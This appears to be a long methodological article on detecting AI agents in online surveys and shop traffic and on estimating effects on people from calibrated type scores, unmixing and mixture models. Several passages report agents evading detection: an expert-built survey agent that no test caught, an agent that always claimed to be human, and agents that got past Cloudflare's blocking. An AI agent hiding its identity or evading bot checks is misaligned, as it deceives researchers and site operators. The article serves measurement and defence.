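In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only five separated the two groups well. Of the other seven, some rarely detected agents and some wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people. Without the in-person group, a researcher could easily have mistaken those people for agents.

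The five good tests were typing patterns, a reverse shibboleth, two kinds of hidden instruction, and Google's automated bot score, reCAPTCHA. Together they flagged 2.4% of the in-person group and every commercial agent that worked alone. They flagged only 67% of responses in which a person helped Atlas, although Zhang and colleagues say a flaw in the survey design may have lowered that figure.

In a further challenge, an expert with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that the tests never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Experts who didn't know the tests built six other agents, and the tests caught all of them. These results suggest keeping the tests secret and changing them often, though this makes the tests harder for outsiders to check.

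### Signed requests, registered agents and blocking

An agent can also identify itself. Under Web Bot Auth, it adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, and the website checks the signature against the operator's published key. Card networks have built similar systems for payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them their own payment credentials, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed requests. A valid signature is hard to fake, so websites that rely on one rarely mislabel a person as an agent.

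The shop can infer almost nothing from a missing signature, because signing is voluntary. *FP-Agent* reports that Atlas, Browser Use, Perplexity's Comet and the open-source Skyvern don't use Web Bot Auth.

Blocking also depends heavily on agents identifying themselves honestly. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria turned on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free plan and sent their seven agents back to the test site. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's public directory of bots. The other six agents finished all the tasks.

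Suppose 500 of a shop's 10,000 visitors are agents, and 200 of those identify themselves. If the shop blocks those 200, it loses its only reliable labels, and 300 of the remaining 9,800 visitors (3.1%) are still agents it can't identify. If it registers the 200 instead, it can measure how declared agents respond to a new page. The other 300 may respond differently, because they probably come from different companies and may be there for different reasons.

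Disclosure laws don't supply the missing labels either. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design AI systems meant for direct interaction with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A second California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI to users who might take them for human.

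All three laws protect people who are in a conversation with an agent. An agent that praises a tent to shoppers without disclosing what it is could fall under the first two. But as written, none of the laws plainly requires an agent to identify itself to a shop when it clicks through the shop's pages, or to a researcher when it fills in a questionnaire.

### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when agents are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 visitors, including 500 agents, a detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people would flag 450 agents and 475 of the 9,500 people. Only about 49% of the 925 flagged visitors are agents, so a shop that deletes every flagged visitor loses more people than agents.

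A detector's advertised precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on the proportion of agents in the test. Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, says that its check for AI-written answers achieved 98.7% precision and a 0.6% false-positive rate. Both figures can be correct only if at least 31% of the test answers came from AI. If 1% of the answers had come from AI, the same false-positive rate would give a precision of at most 63%.

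The share of agents is easier to recover than the label of each visitor. If a is the agent share (1 − q), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

flagged rate = a × d + (1 − a) × f

and solving for a gives

a = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

The shop's flagged rate is 9.25%. Subtracting 5% and dividing by 0.85 gives the true agent share, 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

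The correction works only if the shop knows its current error rates. Suppose an agent maker updates its software and the detection rate falls to 50% without the shop noticing. The flagged rate drops to 7.25%, and the old correction gives an agent share of 2.6%, so the number of agents appears to have almost halved when it hasn't changed. An error in the false-alarm rate can distort the estimate as much, because it applies to the far larger group of people. If that rate rises from 5% to 7% while detection stays at 90%, the correction gives 7.2%.

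Weak detectors also make the estimate noisy, because the correction divides any random error in the flagged rate by d − f, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie's detector catches 27.7% of agents at a 5% false-alarm rate, so the divisor is 0.227 and random errors become more than four times as large.

In the survey tests of Zhang and colleagues, the estimated agent share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate f. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests. If f is 2.4%, the rate measured in person, and the tests catch every agent, the corrected agent share is 3.7%. But people at home can look up answers and paste text, which they are less likely to do with a research assistant nearby. If 6% of honest people fail at home, the corrected share is zero. With only 200 Prolific respondents, the difference from the in-person group could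 also be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues call the two rates comparable.

### From flags to calibrated scores

A shop can turn its flags into type scores. In the example, 51% of flagged visitors are people, so each flagged visitor gets a score of 0.51. Of the 9,075 unflagged visitors, 9,025 are people, so each unflagged visitor gets 0.99. These scores are calibrated, and they average 0.95 across all visitors, which is the true share of people.

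The scores don't stay calibrated if the mix of agents and people changes. At an agent share of 20%, a detector with the same error rates flags 1,800 agents and 400 people, so only 18% of flagged visitors are people. A shop still using the old scores would estimate that 89% of its visitors are people, when the true figure is 80%.

Calibration is also different from the ability to separate people from agents. If 95% of a shop's 10,000 visitors are people, a score of 0.95 for every visitor is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. A detector could also rank every person above every agent and still give scores that are all too high. Published tests of agent detectors tend to report F1 and AUROC, which don't reveal this error.

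To test calibration, the shop needs some participants whose type it knows for certain. It draws a random sample of visitors, establishes who is a person, groups them by score and compares each group's average score with the fraction who are people. If 100 visitors score about 0.8, roughly 80 should be people, though chance could easily produce anything from 72 to 88. The shop should run the comparison separately for each page version and type of device, because scores can be right on average but too low for some groups, such as people who browse by keyboard. When the shop uses the scores to estimate effects, errors that differ between page versions matter most.

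Such labels are hard to get. If 1% of visitors are agents, the shop must verify about 10,000 visitors to find 100 agents. Asking doesn't help, since Westwood's agent always claimed to be human. Researchers' approval of the work can't serve as a label either. In the Prolific records studied in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), researchers approved 99.6% of submissions made with AI help and 99.7% of the rest.

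Researchers usually create their own labels for which participants are people and which are agents. They bring people into a room, recruit students, use surveys that predate language models, or run the agents on their own machines. The labels are then certain, but the sample isn't a random draw from a platform's participants, so it can't show whether detection scores are calibrated on that platform. It also includes only agents the researchers chose, rather than those that strangers send.

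Sehgal and colleagues came closer to observing type directly. They asked 767 weekly ChatGPT users, who had already donated their chat histories for another study, to share their Prolific records too. Of the 425 who did, 408 had usable data. Timestamps showed that 12,564 of their 712,930 survey submissions overlapped with a chat, and the researchers used a language model to classify those chats by whether ChatGPT had contributed to the answers. These labels are still imperfect. The model's labels matched a human reader's for 88 of 100 sampled overlapping submissions, and 76.5% of the participants also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't collect.

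Labels also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria were collecting data. Their May 2026 paper covers seven agents but not Muse, which launched in September and soon accounted for most of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security measured. A shop that trained a detector on those seven agents in the summer would not have known by autumn how well it worked on the most common agent.

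### How many survey respondents are agents?

Westwood concluded from his agent's success that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a person. He called the danger to online surveys potentially existential. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), survey researchers Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues argue that he showed what an agent can do but not how many agents take part.

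The debate had conflated three activities. A person may ask a chatbot for help with an answer, or give an agent a link and let it complete one survey. Or an agent may have its own account on a survey panel and answer study after study without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated the second, but his warning about the whole field holds only if the third is common.

Getting past a panel's checks is much harder than passing those in a single questionnaire. A panel such as Prolific keeps a lasting identity and history for each member, inspects members' devices and looks for unusual patterns across many surveys. An agent must therefore get an account, build up a plausible record and avoid resembling other agents run by the same operator. To bias many studies, an operator would have to do this with many accounts.

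Rothschild and colleagues also object to the evidence that AI answers are already common. Westwood withheld his agent's code, so other researchers can't test his main result. In a follow-up, Westwood and Frederick reported a rate of suspected AI use without publishing the questionnaire, the sampling method or the analysis. Rothschild and colleagues add that Westwood and Frederick gave no sign of using the known methods for discouraging and screening out AI help, so their rate is probably higher than a typical researcher would see.

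One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, which they disclose. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. Neither fact shows that the reply's argument is wrong, and later work by Zhang and colleagues supports part of it. They independently checked that the platforms with low failure rates have enrollment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents, and their undetectable agent cost six times what it could earn.

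The cost argument may not last. Panda and colleagues completed their 600 runs in about three hours on one machine, although their survey didn't try to detect automated typing. The identity argument also has a gap. CloudResearch, another recruiting company, requires a government ID and a matching selfie, which shows that a real person owns the account but not that this person answers the questions. If a verified member has an agent do the work, only the behavioral checks can catch it.

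Several groups have now tried to measure participation. They count different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents whom Prolific's checker flagged as agents | 11–16% on Amazon's MTurk, at most 1% on every other platform |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five tests | 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6–19.6% on five other platforms, 41.0% on MTurk |
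| Asher and colleagues | Respondents whose keystrokes suggested that the answer came from elsewhere | About 9% on Prolific |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions to which ChatGPT contributed | 1.0% on Prolific |

The first row is the most direct estimate of agents working alone. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the checker, which correctly classified 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. Westwood declined to take part and objects that outsiders can't test the checker. The objection is serious because the 125 surveys came from only five agents, one of them Prolific's own, and provide little evidence that the checker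 would catch an agent built to avoid detection.

Even on MTurk, a long-established marketplace for small online tasks, most of the flagged respondents may not have been AI agents. Their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots that Gordon's team ran on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. The flagged accounts look more like scripted bots, which are automated but are not AI agents.

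People also produce some of the bad data. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, studied MTurk accounts with a history of poor answers between 2018 and 2023. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, he described showing the account holders pictures of objects such as an eggplant, which speakers of Indian English call a brinjal. Of these respondents, 96% used the Indian English names. Video interviews showed that they were real people, often with limited English, who wanted the payment. A test that treats poor answers as a sign of software would have classified them all as bots.

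The two lower rows of the table mostly concern people who get help from AI. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants answering open-ended questions and looked for text that the participants couldn't have typed. Sehgal and colleagues covered more than 127,000 studies, many of which required no writing, and could detect only ChatGPT use. Because the two papers measured different things, their results can both be right. In the Sehgal data, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but the 5% of workers who used it most produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

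A failed test in the Zhang study can also mean that a person pasted an answer, and Zhang and colleagues write that some platforms appear to have few agents. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) therefore go too far in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* when they read the results as proof that agents are already corrupting surveys. The evidence from 2026 best fits a share of about 1% or less for agents working alone on the better-vetted platforms, a somewhat larger share of people who get help from a chatbot, and a serious problem on MTurk. The estimate for agents is better read as a minimum, because it leaves out any agent that none of these checks can detect.

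Even a small share of AI-assisted responses can bias a result, depending on how they differ from the others. In a simulation by Asher and colleagues, a treatment effect fell from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations when 10% of participants used AI, the same drop that would occur if those participants didn't respond to the treatment at all. Westwood and Frederick projected that AI help in 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. To do that, those responses would have to differ from the others by about 52 percentage points.

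## Estimating the effect on people from a probability for each participant

A shop that can't tell which visitors are people can still estimate a new page's effect on people if it has a calibrated probability that each visitor is a person. This works if the probabilities vary across visitors, the signals behind them don't also predict how strongly a person, or an agent, responds to the page, and there are no spillovers between visitors. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) covers the harder case in which people and agents influence each other.

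Suppose half of the shop's visitors are people, a far smaller share than most shops would see. The new page leads people to put 0.5 more items in their carts on average and agents to put in 0.4 fewer, so τ_H is +0.5 and τ_A is −0.4. Effects do sometimes have opposite signs, as in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), where the same warning moved people and GPT agents in opposite directions.

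Before it assigns a page, the shop records a signal that is "person" for 80% of people and "agent" for 80% of agents. The two types are equally common, so the calibrated score is 0.8 for visitors with a "person" signal and 0.2 for the others.

| Signal | Score | Effect in this group |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" (half of visitors) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.32 |
| "Agent" (half of visitors) | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.22 |

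The shop can measure both effects because it randomized the pages within each group. Their average is the pooled effect, 0.05, which is a tenth of the human effect.

### Why filtering and weighting fall short

Keeping only the likely humans gives an estimate of 0.32, which is closer to 0.5 but still too low because one in five of the remaining visitors is an agent.

Weighting keeps every visitor but counts each in proportion to the type score. The shop's estimate is then 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × (−0.22), or 0.212, which is worse than the estimate from filtering on the same scores. The low-scoring group is mostly agents, and its members still count with a weight of 0.2 each. As a result, agents make up 32% of the total weight, compared with 20% of the filtered sample.

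Adding more visitors would not correct either estimate. Lan, Kallus and Chou (2026), in *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes*, prove that, even with perfectly calibrated scores, both estimates converge to a weighted average of the effects on the different types. With two types, this average lies between τ_H and τ_A, and it equals τ_H only if every score is 0 or 1 or the two effects are the same.

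A shop whose detector separates people from agents more clearly could filter more strictly. If it kept only visitors with scores above 0.95, fewer than 5% of them would be agents, and the error would be smaller than 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, which is good enough for many decisions. But the sample would be smaller, and the people in it would be those who look least like software, so the filter may exclude someone who browses by keyboard.

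### Solving for the two effects

Unmixing treats the two measured effects as two equations with two unknowns:

0.8 × τ_H + 0.2 × τ_A = 0.32

0.2 × τ_H + 0.8 × τ_A = −0.22

Multiplying the first equation by four and subtracting the second removes τ_A and leaves 3 × τ_H = 1.5, so the human effect is 0.5. Substituting that into either equation gives an effect of −0.4 for agents, so the shop has recovered both effects without learning which visitors were agents.

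Real scores take many values, but the idea is the same. Among visitors with score Q, the average effect is

effect at Q = Q × τ_H + (1 − Q) × τ_A

which is a straight line when plotted against Q. At Q = 0 the line gives the effect on agents, and at Q = 1 it gives the effect on people. The shop fits the line to the visitors it has and reads off the two ends, even if no visitor scores exactly 0 or 1.

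The equations use the same τ_H in both groups, so people with an "agent" signal must respond to the page as strongly, on average, as people with a "person" signal. The same must hold for agents. Lan and colleagues call this condition treatment-effect sufficiency. The method depends mostly on this condition, which AI agents make harder to satisfy.

### A method built for viewers' moods

Lan and colleagues developed unmixing at Netflix to learn whether new recommendations work better on viewers who are looking for something new than on viewers who are rewatching an old favorite. Netflix doesn't observe which mood a viewer is in, just as the shop doesn't observe which participants are agents. Applying the method to people and agents is an analogy, but the mathematics doesn't depend on what the hidden classes are.

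Their scores come from a hidden Markov model. Under this model, each viewer moves from day to day between a few unseen states, each of which makes some actions more likely. They fit the model to users outside the analysis, then calculate the probability that each viewer in the experiment is in each state when the experiment begins. As with bot filters, the scores depend only on behavior from before the experiment. The shop would use a visitor's earlier sessions and the network address and browser details on arrival.

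The method needs scores that differ enough between participants. With several classes, this is a rank condition: the average outer product of each participant's probability vector with itself must be an invertible matrix. With two types, the scores only need to vary. If every visitor scored 0.5, the shop would get the same equation from every group.

The analyst estimates both effects with a regression. When half of the visitors see each page, the analyst doubles each visitor's outcome and flips its sign if the visitor saw the old page. The average of these numbers over any group estimates the difference between the pages for that group. Regressing the numbers on Q and 1 − Q, with no intercept, gives τ_H and τ_A as the coefficients. The analyst doesn't have to model how much anyone would have bought on the old page.

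The last step adjusts for errors in the score model. If the model's parameters are slightly wrong, the scores are too, and a bigger experiment doesn't remove the resulting bias. Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make the training histories most probable, where the slope of the likelihood is zero. Lan and colleagues calculate the slope again on the earlier histories of the experiment's own participants. If it isn't zero, it indicates which way the parameters are off, and they convert it into an adjustment to the estimated effects. This is roughly the same as updating the model by one step on those histories. With the adjustment, halving the model's error reduces its contribution to the error in the estimated effects to about a quarter, instead of a half.

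The theory behind this correction assumes that the training histories and the experiment's histories come from the same distribution. A shop would violate this assumption if it fitted its model in August 2026 and ran its experiment in October, after Muse had arrived.

### How well it worked

Lan and colleagues first simulated three equally common moods with effects of −1, 0 and +1, so guessing a participant's mood would be right a third of the time. They gave every method the exact scores. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) with 50,000 participants.

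| Accuracy of the signal | Unmixing | Assigning each participant to the likeliest mood | Weighting by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.139 | 0.735 | 0.808 |
| 60% | 0.035 | 0.490 | 0.686 |
| 80% | 0.021 | 0.245 | 0.417 |
| 95% | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.119 |

The confidence intervals differed even more. About 95% of the unmixing intervals contained the true effect, as they should, compared with 31 to 32% of the intervals from the other two methods at every accuracy below 100%. That figure is close to a third because both methods shrink the effects toward zero in this design. Their intervals still contain the true effect for the one mood whose effect is zero, but they almost always miss the effects of the other two moods.

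Larger samples made these intervals less reliable. With a 95% accurate signal and 500 participants, assigning everyone to their most likely mood gave intervals that contained the true value 92.6% of the time. With 50,000 participants, coverage fell to 31.5% because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

In one part of the simulation, with a 40% accurate signal and only 500 participants, unmixing had a typical error of 1.386, compared with 0.760 for the cruder method. Its estimates were unbiased but varied too widely to be much use.

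In a second simulation, Lan and colleagues also had to fit the score model. They trained it on 600 simulated viewers with 21 days of history each, then analyzed an experiment on 50,000 others. Intervals from plain unmixing contained the true value 85.9% of the time, and the correction raised this to 93.0%. The correction also cut the mean squared error by 31.4%, averaged over training sets of 600 and 1,200 viewers. Another way of calculating the correction increased the error under one pattern of effects. The simulated histories came from the same kind of model that Lan and colleagues fitted, and real visitors' histories can't be expected to match it so exactly.

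The Netflix experiment covered about 24 million users and compared the existing recommendations with three versions of a new system. The researchers fitted a model with five states to 180 days of history from 10% of the users, then estimated effects on the other 90%. They measured the number of days users were active. All three versions produced a significant increase for viewers in the two most engaged states, broad engagement and continuing a series. There was little evidence of a benefit for inactive viewers, occasional viewers or those who mostly rewatched.

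These results are plausible, but nobody can check them, because there is no record of each viewer's actual mood. For that purpose, a mood can be defined as whatever state the model finds. Whether a visitor is an agent doesn't depend on the model, and a model given a shop's histories might just as easily separate weekend browsers from weekday buyers as agents from people. The shop needs some visitors of known type to confirm that its score identifies agents.

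Unmixing also needs the right number of types. Lan and colleagues construct an example with three types, whose true effects are 0, 0 and 1. Unmixing with a model that allows for only two types gives estimated effects of −1/6 and 5/6, so one type appears to be harmed although the treatment harms nobody. A shop whose visitors include people, shopping agents and price scrapers could make the same mistake with a two-type model.

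### The price of a weak score

Unmixing works by exaggerating the difference between groups, and it exaggerates their random errors as well. Write D₁ for the measured effect in the "person" group and D₂ for the effect in the "agent" group. With an 80% accurate signal, solving the two equations gives

τ_H = 1.33 × D₁ − 0.33 × D₂

If D₁ and D₂ each have standard error s, the standard error of the human effect is s × √(1.33² + 0.33²), or about 1.4s. With a 60% accurate signal, the formula becomes 3 × D₁ − 2 × D₂, and the standard error is 3.6s. An estimate from only the likely humans would have a standard error of s in both cases.

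The required sample size rises with the square of these numbers. The shop needs 1.9 times as many visitors at 80% accuracy as it would with perfect labels, and 13 times as many at 60%.

In the example, filtering has a bias of −0.18, so despite its extra noise, unmixing has the smaller typical error whenever s is below about 0.19. If the number of items in a cart has a standard deviation of 1, around 110 visitors in each signal group are enough. But both effects in the example are large. If they were a tenth as big, the shop would need about 11,000 visitors per group for unmixing to have the smaller error, or 37,000 with a 60% accurate signal.

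Estimates of the human effect are much more precise when agents are rare. Suppose 5% of visitors are agents and the signal is still right for 80% of each type. The scores are then 0.99 and 0.83, and the standard error of the human effect is about 1.2 times that of the pooled effect, while the standard error of the effect on agents is 14 times that of the pooled effect. But the correction is also smaller when agents are rare, because the pooled effect, now 0.455, is closer to the human effect.

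### Measuring the gap between people and agents

A shop may also want to know how much more people buy than agents do on the same page. This is a difference in outcomes, not the effect of a treatment. Kurbucz (2026), in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, shows how to estimate such a difference from type scores.

Take the same visitors and suppose that 4% of people and 1% of agents buy. The purchase rate is 3.4% in the "person" group and 1.6% in the "agent" group, so treating the signals as labels gives a gap of 1.8 percentage points, when the true gap is 3. Kurbucz's formula divides by how informative the scores are:

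gap = average of (score − expected score) × (outcome − expected outcome) / variance of the score

The two scores are 0.3 above and below their average of 0.5, and the two purchase rates are 0.9 percentage points above and below their average of 2.5%. The average product of these deviations is 0.27, and dividing it by the variance of the scores, 0.09, gives 3 percentage points.

Analysts often want to compare people and agents that use the same kind of device or are in the same country. The expected score and outcome are then the averages among visitors with the same values of these controls, and the denominator, which Kurbucz calls V*, is the variance in the score that the controls don't explain.

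The method fails exactly when V* is zero, that is, when the controls completely determine the score. If a shop scores visitors by browser and hour of the day, then controls for both, visitors with the same controls all have the same score, so there is nothing left to compare. Kurbucz proves that no other formula would work either, by constructing a range of models that have different gaps but produce identical data. When V* is close to zero, the method still works in principle, but the estimate is too imprecise to be useful. In simulations with 1,000 observations and a true gap of 1, the typical error was 0.16 when V* was 0.056, 2.6 when V* was 0.002, and almost 25,000 when V* was close to zero. The intervals widened to match and still covered the true gap about 95% of the time, so their width showed when an estimate was unreliable.

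Kurbucz's *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) turns this into a check that an analyst can run before looking at any outcomes, because calculating V* requires only the scores and the controls. If V* is tiny, the score needs additional signals that the comparison doesn't control for.

The same formula gives the gap between the two treatment effects if we replace each visitor's outcome with the doubled, signed version from Lan and colleagues' regression. In the example, the ratio is then 0.3 × 0.27 / 0.09 = 0.9, which is τ_H − τ_A. Kurbucz's results on faulty scores therefore apply to unmixing too.

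### When the scores are wrong

Suppose no score is off by more than δ. Kurbucz shows that the estimated gap can then be wrong by at most this fraction of its true size:

δ × (average distance between score and expected score) / V*

If the shop's scores may be off by five percentage points, the limit is 0.05 × 0.3 / 0.09, or 17%, with an 80% accurate signal. With a 60% accurate signal it is 50%.

Both limits are attainable. If the shop believes its signal is 80% accurate when it is really 75% accurate, unmixing gives a human effect of 0.425 instead of the true 0.5. If it believes 60% when the accuracy is really 55%, unmixing gives 0.275. The same five-point error causes three times as much bias with the weaker signal. In Kurbucz's simulations, which had a V* of about 0.02, a five-point error in the worst direction biased the gap by 43%.

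Some errors in the scores cause less bias. If both scores are five points too high, the estimated gap between the effects is still 0.9, though the estimated effect on people is slightly low, at 0.455. The bias is proportional to the true gap, so miscalibrated scores alone cannot produce an estimated gap when the true gap is zero.

The scores must also be calibrated among visitors with the same values of the controls. If device is a control, the shop can test this on visitors of known type by checking whether device helps predict type after accounting for the score. If it does, the shop can recalibrate the scores.

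### Signals that affect more than the score

Recalibration can't help if the other assumption fails, which is that the signals are unrelated to the outcome within each type. In *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026), Kurbucz tested the approach on real data with true labels for comparison.

The method worked well on data from 464,700 registered voters in one North Carolina county. Kurbucz used it to estimate how far turnout differed between racial groups, using only the probability of each race given a voter's surname. Based on the race voters reported themselves, Hispanic turnout was 0.551 standard deviations below white turnout. The surname probabilities gave an estimate of 0.520, while assigning each voter to the most likely race gave 0.454. For Asian voters, the gap based on self-reported race was 0.525, and the two estimates were 0.524 and 0.428 respectively. The method did worse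 on the small gap for Black voters, which it estimated at 0.011 instead of 0.076.

It failed on census records for about 30,000 people. The model predicted race from facts such as occupation and family relationships, and the outcome was having a high income. For one combination of the racial gaps, the estimate was −0.472, when the true labels gave −0.065. The scores were already well calibrated, so recalibrating them changed almost nothing. The estimate was off because occupation affects income directly, whatever a person's race. In a third dataset, on forest cover, recalibration fixed badly calibrated scores but made the final estimate worse.

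A surname is a good signal because, given race and neighborhood, it has almost no connection with voting. Most signals that separate people from agents are more like occupation, which does have such a connection. How fast visitors click, how many products they compare and whether they scroll through the pictures all help to identify agents, but they also plausibly affect how visitors respond to a page full of photographs.

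### Agents that look most like people

The agents that the detector mistakes for people cause the most trouble. Suppose a fifth of the shop's agents work from screenshots of the page and browse at a human pace. They get a "person" signal and respond to the photographs as people do, with an effect of +0.5. The other agents read the page's code, get an "agent" signal and have an effect of −0.625. The average effect for agents is still −0.4, and every score remains perfectly calibrated.

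Everyone in the "person" group now has an effect of 0.5, so the measured effect there is 0.5. In the "agent" group it is −0.4. Unmixing gives an agent effect of −0.7 and a human effect of 0.8, which is far too high. The method assumes that the agents hidden in the "person" group lowered its average, as agents elsewhere do, so it raises the human estimate to correct for a reduction that didn't happen. Keeping only the likely humans gives the correct effect of 0.5.

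There is some reason to expect this pattern, because the habits that make an agent hard to spot are part of how it behaves. In a social media simulation described in *SimSpark* (2025), participants found it easier to tell agents from real users when the agents had no social habits or no daily life to post about. The experiments had only 25 participants each and did not measure how the agents responded to a treatment. An agent in its owner's browser is a clearer example, since it can score as a person and may also know enough about the owner to shop as the owner would.

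Weighting by the score gives the right answer under the opposite assumption, that people and agents with the same signals respond alike. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) proves the equivalent result for differences in outcomes and illustrates it with a lender that doesn't record race. The lender approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and nobody in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighborhood and 30% of the poor one, and group B the rest, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. Weighting recovers both. Assigning everyone to their neighborhood's majority group gives 100% and 0%, and unmixing would give 175% and −75%.

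Impossible numbers like these are a sign that something is wrong, but the shop's 0.8 looks reasonable. With more than two score levels, the shop can also check whether the measured effects fall on a straight line. A bend is evidence against the assumption, but a straight line doesn't prove it, because the agents' response might rise steadily with the score.

Lan and colleagues offer two partial remedies. An analyst can unmix separately within groups, such as phone and desktop users, which allows effects to differ between groups but requires the scores to vary within each one. An analyst can also state how much effects might plausibly vary with the signals within a type and calculate the largest resulting error. In the shop's example, if that variation had a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated human effect could be off by up to 0.13 with an 80% accurate signal and by up to 0.49 with a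 60% accurate one.

Here too, the estimate for people is more accurate when agents are rare. However wrong the two estimates are, their average, weighted by the true shares of people and agents, equals the pooled effect. A large error for a small group of agents therefore means a small error for people. If agents made up 5% of visitors and a fifth of those agents were the same look-alikes, unmixing would give a human effect of 0.516.

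The best protection is a signal that, like a surname, helps identify which group a participant belongs to but has little else to do with the outcome. One fair example is the 13 processor cores that ChatGPT Agent's cloud machines reported, because the number of cores has little to do with whether a shopper likes photographs. However, this signal identifies only one company's agents, which may not respond as other agents do.

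## Estimating effects without a detector

A shop that doesn't know the type of any of its visitors can't check whether its type scores are calibrated, so it can't safely use them to separate people from agents. It can instead use a mixture model to look for two types in the visitors' behavior. If it assumes only that agents make up at most some share of its visitors, it can calculate bounds on the human effect.

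### Counting equations

A mixture model treats the data as coming from several unlabeled groups, each with its own behavior. Suppose half of the visitors who see the new page put something in their carts. With two types, this means that

0.5 = q × (people's cart rate) + (1 − q) × (agents' cart rate)

This is one equation with three unknowns. People's rate could be 60% and agents' rate 10% with a human share of 0.8, or both rates could be 50% with any human share. Data from more visitors wouldn't help us choose between these explanations.

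A second measure helps, but it still leaves too many unknowns. Suppose the shop also knows whether each visitor opened customer reviews before the experiment began. The two yes/no measures sort visitors into four groups: those who did both things, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three of them can vary freely. There are five unknowns, which are the human share and the rates of both behaviors among humans and among agents. The count is this low only if the measures are independent within each type, so that humans who open reviews are just as likely to fill a cart as humans who don't.

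If half of the visitors opened reviews, half filled a cart and 29% did both, all three rows of this table fit the data exactly.

| Human share | Opened reviews (people, agents) | Filled a cart (people, agents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60%, 10% | 60%, 10% |
| 0.8 | 58%, 18% | 62.5%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% |

The top two rows have the same human share, so even a shop that knew q couldn't work out people's cart rate.

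A third yes/no measure, such as whether the visitor had ever come in the evening, gives eight groups and seven free probabilities. There are also seven unknowns (the human share and three rates for each type), and the equations now have a solution.

The solution uses the fact that two measures that are unrelated within each type will still be related among all visitors if people and agents differ on both. The covariance of two yes/no measures is the share of visitors who did both minus the product of the two separate shares, here 0.29 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.04. In a two-type mixture,

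covariance of two measures = q × (1 − q) × gap₁ × gap₂

where each gap is the people's rate minus the agents' rate. For three measures, the average product of each visitor's deviations from the three overall rates is

q × (1 − q) × (1 − 2q) × gap₁ × gap₂ × gap₃

Suppose 70% of people and 20% of agents have come in the evening. All three gaps are then 50 percentage points, all three covariances are 0.04, and the three-way average is −0.012. Squaring the three-way average and dividing it by the product of the covariances cancels the gaps:

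(1 − 2q)² / (q × (1 − q)) = 0.000144 / 0.000064 = 2.25

This gives a human share of either 0.8 or 0.2. If it is 0.8, the cart rate on the new page is 60% for people and 10% for agents. If it is 0.2, those rates are swapped.

The shop repeats the calculation for visitors who saw the old page. If it finds cart rates of 50% and 20%, the new page's effect is +10 points for one group and −10 points for the other, and the pooled effect is +6 points. The shop has separated the two effects without a type score, but it still has to decide which group is human.

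### What the theorems require

Real measures are often amounts or times rather than yes/no answers. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture*, Hall and Zhou (2003) studied measures of any kind without assuming a shape for their distributions. Their example was a set of medical tests given to patients when nobody knows for certain who has the disease. They proved that two measures leave a family of solutions with two free numbers, which matches the count of five unknowns and three equations. Three or more measures determine the groups' shares and the distribution of every measure in each group, but not which group is which.

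The result requires the measures to be independent within each group and every pair of measures to be related in the full data. If a pair is unrelated, at least one of its measures has the same distribution in both groups and can't help separate them. The shop can test whether each pair is related because it observes the full data.

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) extended the result to any known number of groups. Three measures are still enough if the groups' distributions on each measure are linearly independent, meaning that no group's distribution is a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights. With two groups, the distributions on each measure only need to differ.

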